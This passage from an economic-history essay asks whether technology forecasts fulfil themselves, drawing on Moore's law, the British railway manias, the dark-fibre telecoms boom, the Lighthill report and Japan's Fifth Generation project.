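Whatever set the pace of chip improvement, keeping it up became more and more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen also worked on the separate study of spillovers between American firms.

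In the 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the wages of highly educated workers. For conglomerates, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went on chips. Between 1971 and 2014 this measure rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Progress per researcher therefore fell by 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting give a rise in effort of between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone the rise is 347-fold, but Intel was a new company in 1971, with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

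Chip research had diminishing returns, in that constant effort would have produced slower and slower growth. But chip density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 6.7%, so returns by the measure used earlier for AI were about 5, compared with the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI algorithms. Laboratories had to raise their effort by only about 14% per doubling of density to keep to the schedule.

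The table uses Jones's idea-production equation to estimate what would have happened with less effort, assuming that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries at any given time.

| Growth of research effort, 1971–2014 | Density in 2014 (1971 = 1) | When actual chips reached that density | Doubling time by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-fold (actual) | 3 million | 2014 | 2 years |
| 4.2-fold (half the growth rate) | 32,000 | 2001 | 3.5 years |
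| None | 1,100 | 1991 | 7.8 years |

If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were in 1991. Belief in Moore's law could therefore have made a great difference if it led firms to expand their research, though belief alone could not have kept the law going.

The data do not show how much of the expansion came from belief in Moore's law. Moore reports that the industry's revenue grew about a hundredfold between 1968 and 2004, so firms could have paid for far more research out of sales, whatever they thought of his forecast. The law may have affected the timing and direction of research more than its total amount.

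Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline. After 25 doublings a chip is over 30 million times as dense, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. This is a fair objection to treating exponential growth as normal, but it doesn't change the estimate of the effort.

### After the roadmap

The last international roadmap, in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in about 2021. That year MIT Technology Review reported that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt" and that Intel had postponed its next generation of chips from 2016 to 2017. Intel's troubles lasted beyond 2017, and Lécuyer dates the end of its dominance to the mid-2010s.

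The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought new generations of chips into mass production in 2020 and 2022, each with more transistors in the same area. Progress became slower and more expensive, but the pessimistic forecast was wrong. If the industry's forecasts had simply fulfilled themselves, TSMC would have stopped too. Mollick describes an earlier forecast that was also wrong. Engineers expected printing chips with light to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and some firms paid for costly alternatives, but improved versions of the old method kept working.

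The end of the roadmap is imperfect evidence of what happens without coordination, because by then only four companies were still making the most advanced chips, and they could deal with their suppliers directly. In 2012, for example, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and to help pay for its research. Designers also found other ways to make chips more useful, such as specialising them for particular tasks. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel considers fears of stagnation in computing power premature, even though shrinking transistors is reaching physical limits.

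### The railway mania

Investors in the British railway mania of the 1840s were betting on the traffic and profits of a technology that already worked, and their forecast clearly came before the investment. Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, and Parliament authorised a record 4,538 miles of line in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, more than twice the military budget (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

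FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts peak railway investment at 7% of GDP and half of the country's investment. That share of GDP is about three times what the big cloud companies expect to spend in the United States in 2026. Estimates of total railway investment differ. Odlyzko puts it at 15% to 20% of a year's GDP in work on a later mania, but the 2010 manuscript compares it to $4 trillion in the United States in 2010, which is over a quarter of a year's GDP.

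The expected profits did not arrive, and an index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that were originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Investors could have seen the danger with simple arithmetic. In 1845 a mile of railway cost about £35,000 to build and brought in less than £3,500 a year. Even before running costs, this was a return of just under 10%, the dividend Brontë's line had been paying.

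Odlyzko argues that investors ignored for years reliable figures showing that demand would be too low. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges them less harshly, finding that they forecast short-term changes in dividends well but could not predict longer-term ones. After adjusting for short-term growth, Campbell finds that railway shares were priced consistently with those of other companies. However, good short-term forecasts are little help in valuing a project that takes years to build and decades to repay its cost.

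Forecasts of a national railway network in Britain proved correct, but investors who expected large dividends from it lost money. The country had about 2,200 miles of line in 1844 and roughly 6,000 in 1850, and trains still run on many of the routes. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honour to the country "mechanically or scientifically" but great failures commercially.

Construction also outlasted the optimism that had started it. Parliament authorised only eight miles of new line in 1850, but investment that year was still higher than in any year before 1845. Companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. A loss of confidence may therefore take years to stop a building boom.

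Without the speculative mania, Britain would probably still have built its main lines, but later and with less duplication. Governments in other countries helped pay for railways, so a mania was evidently not the only way to get them. Most of the investment went into laying more track rather than inventing something new, much as firms in Caballero's model install more of an existing technology.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the British railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half as large as that of the 1840s. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but the lines proved profitable and the original investors earned more than the market as a whole. By the 1840s, people could point to a crash after which railways had still done well. Odlyzko traces the mistakes of the second mania to this earlier success, which helped persuade people to believe a forecast that proved wrong.

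### Dark fibre

In the late 1990s, executives at the American telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. In reality it was roughly doubling each year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate and about 16-fold at the actual rate.

American companies laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre, according to *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026). Odlyzko puts the cost of the long-distance networks at around $100 billion over several years, or 1% of American GDP in 2000. Goswami puts the cost of all the cable at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be several per cent of GDP. At the peak, 85% to 95% of the fibre was unused. WorldCom, Global Crossing and most of the other builders went bankrupt, and most of their investors lost their money.

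Building the network did not make the traffic forecast come true. Technical progress made the surplus worse, because new equipment could carry far more data on the same cable by sending many colours of light down one strand. But the fibre stayed in the ground, and by 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that companies could start businesses that would once have been far too expensive to run. Within about a decade, online video, cloud computing and other services had absorbed the spare capacity.

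Optical equipment was improving, so bandwidth would have become cheaper even without the boom, but the overbuilding probably brought the low prices forward by some years. This effect depended on fibre lasting for decades. AI chips become obsolete much sooner, so a similar surplus of chips would be worth less to whoever bought it from a bankrupt owner.

### Lighthill's pessimism

A forecast of failure can also fulfil itself if it drives away the funding needed to prove it wrong. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Lighthill argued that programs that solved small puzzles would fail on real problems because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step faces 100,000 sequences after five steps and 100 billion billion after 20. He expected better results in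 narrow fields, where people could give programs specialised knowledge.

The council then withdrew most of its support for AI, and research survived at only a few British universities. Some researchers left the country, including Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of neural networks, who took a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

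Lighthill's pessimism probably fulfilled itself as a forecast about British research, but he had also identified a real weakness in the methods. If the cuts alone had stopped progress, laboratories that kept their funding should have done much better. American agencies also reduced AI funding in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted the military to pay only for research with military uses, but groups at Stanford and elsewhere continued. One of their best-known successes, MYCIN, used several hundred rules from specialists to recommend treatments for blood infections. This was the kind of narrow field that Lighthill had expected to be more promising, and general reasoning remained out of reach.

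### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's MITI launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan costing about $400 million. Its engineers were to build computers with many processors that could reason from logical rules and converse in ordinary language. The announcement prompted other governments to spend before the project had produced anything. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, returning to AI research after largely abandoning it, and the American military began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Governments could be unsure that Japan would succeed and still invest, because they feared being left behind if it did.

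The project built working machines, but few people found a use for them, and they fell far short of the abilities its planners had forecast. Lack of money is a poor explanation, since MITI supported the project for the full ten years. One problem was that ordinary processors were improving quickly and steadily, as Moore had forecast, so special machines soon lost their advantage. American makers of computers designed for AI programs lost their market in 1987 for the same reason.

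MITI's earlier chip programme cost about $600 million, including the companies' share, and also brought rival firms together around a common plan. But its engineers were trying to catch up with American companies in making a standard product, whereas the Fifth Generation engineers wanted to build something nobody had yet built. Money and a shared timetable may be much more effective when people already know roughly what to build. Two programmes are too few to establish this, and the chip programme also had more money over a shorter period.

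Expert systems, whose market collapsed in the late 1980s, were also limited by their method. Their rules were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their writers had not foreseen. The loss of confidence then made it harder to raise money for AI of any kind, including neural networks, which still had room to improve. In 2012, University of Toronto researchers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained by a method already well known in the 1980s.

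More optimism in 1988 might have led researchers to some of the necessary improvements sooner, but they could not have bought the equipment. The Toronto network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on two graphics chips. If transistor counts doubled every two years, chips in 2012 had about 4,000 times as many transistors as in 1988. Computer gamers had paid for much of the development of graphics chips, and the photographs came from the internet. Pessimism may have delayed neural networks by some years, but it is unlikely to account for all 24 years.

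### Famous cases and missing controls

All these cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Moore's law is well known because it kept working. In the same 1975 talk, Moore extrapolated the size of silicon wafers and got 57 inches for the year 2000, when the industry was moving to 12-inch wafers. He meant to show how ridiculous such extrapolations can be, and nobody built a factory based on this one. With manias, the bias is towards failures. Odlyzko notes that spectacular collapses dominate the literature, so few people know about the profitable boom of the 1830s.

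Suppose people widely believed 100 bold forecasts about technology and ignored another 100, and ten in each group came true. Belief would have made no difference to the success rate. But a historian who studied only famous successes would find ten forecasts that people had believed and invested in before they came true, and could easily conclude that all ten were self-fulfilling.

None of the cases has a proper control either. We can't observe a chip industry that had never heard of Moore's law, or a Britain in which the Science Research Council ignored Lighthill. Magnetic disks and MITI's two programmes are only rough substitutes, since they differed in many ways besides what people believed. To get a fairer sample, a researcher could collect all the forecasts in old trade magazines and company plans, including the forgotten ones, and compare how much money followed each. Even then, investors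 may have backed the forecasts that were most likely to come true anyway.
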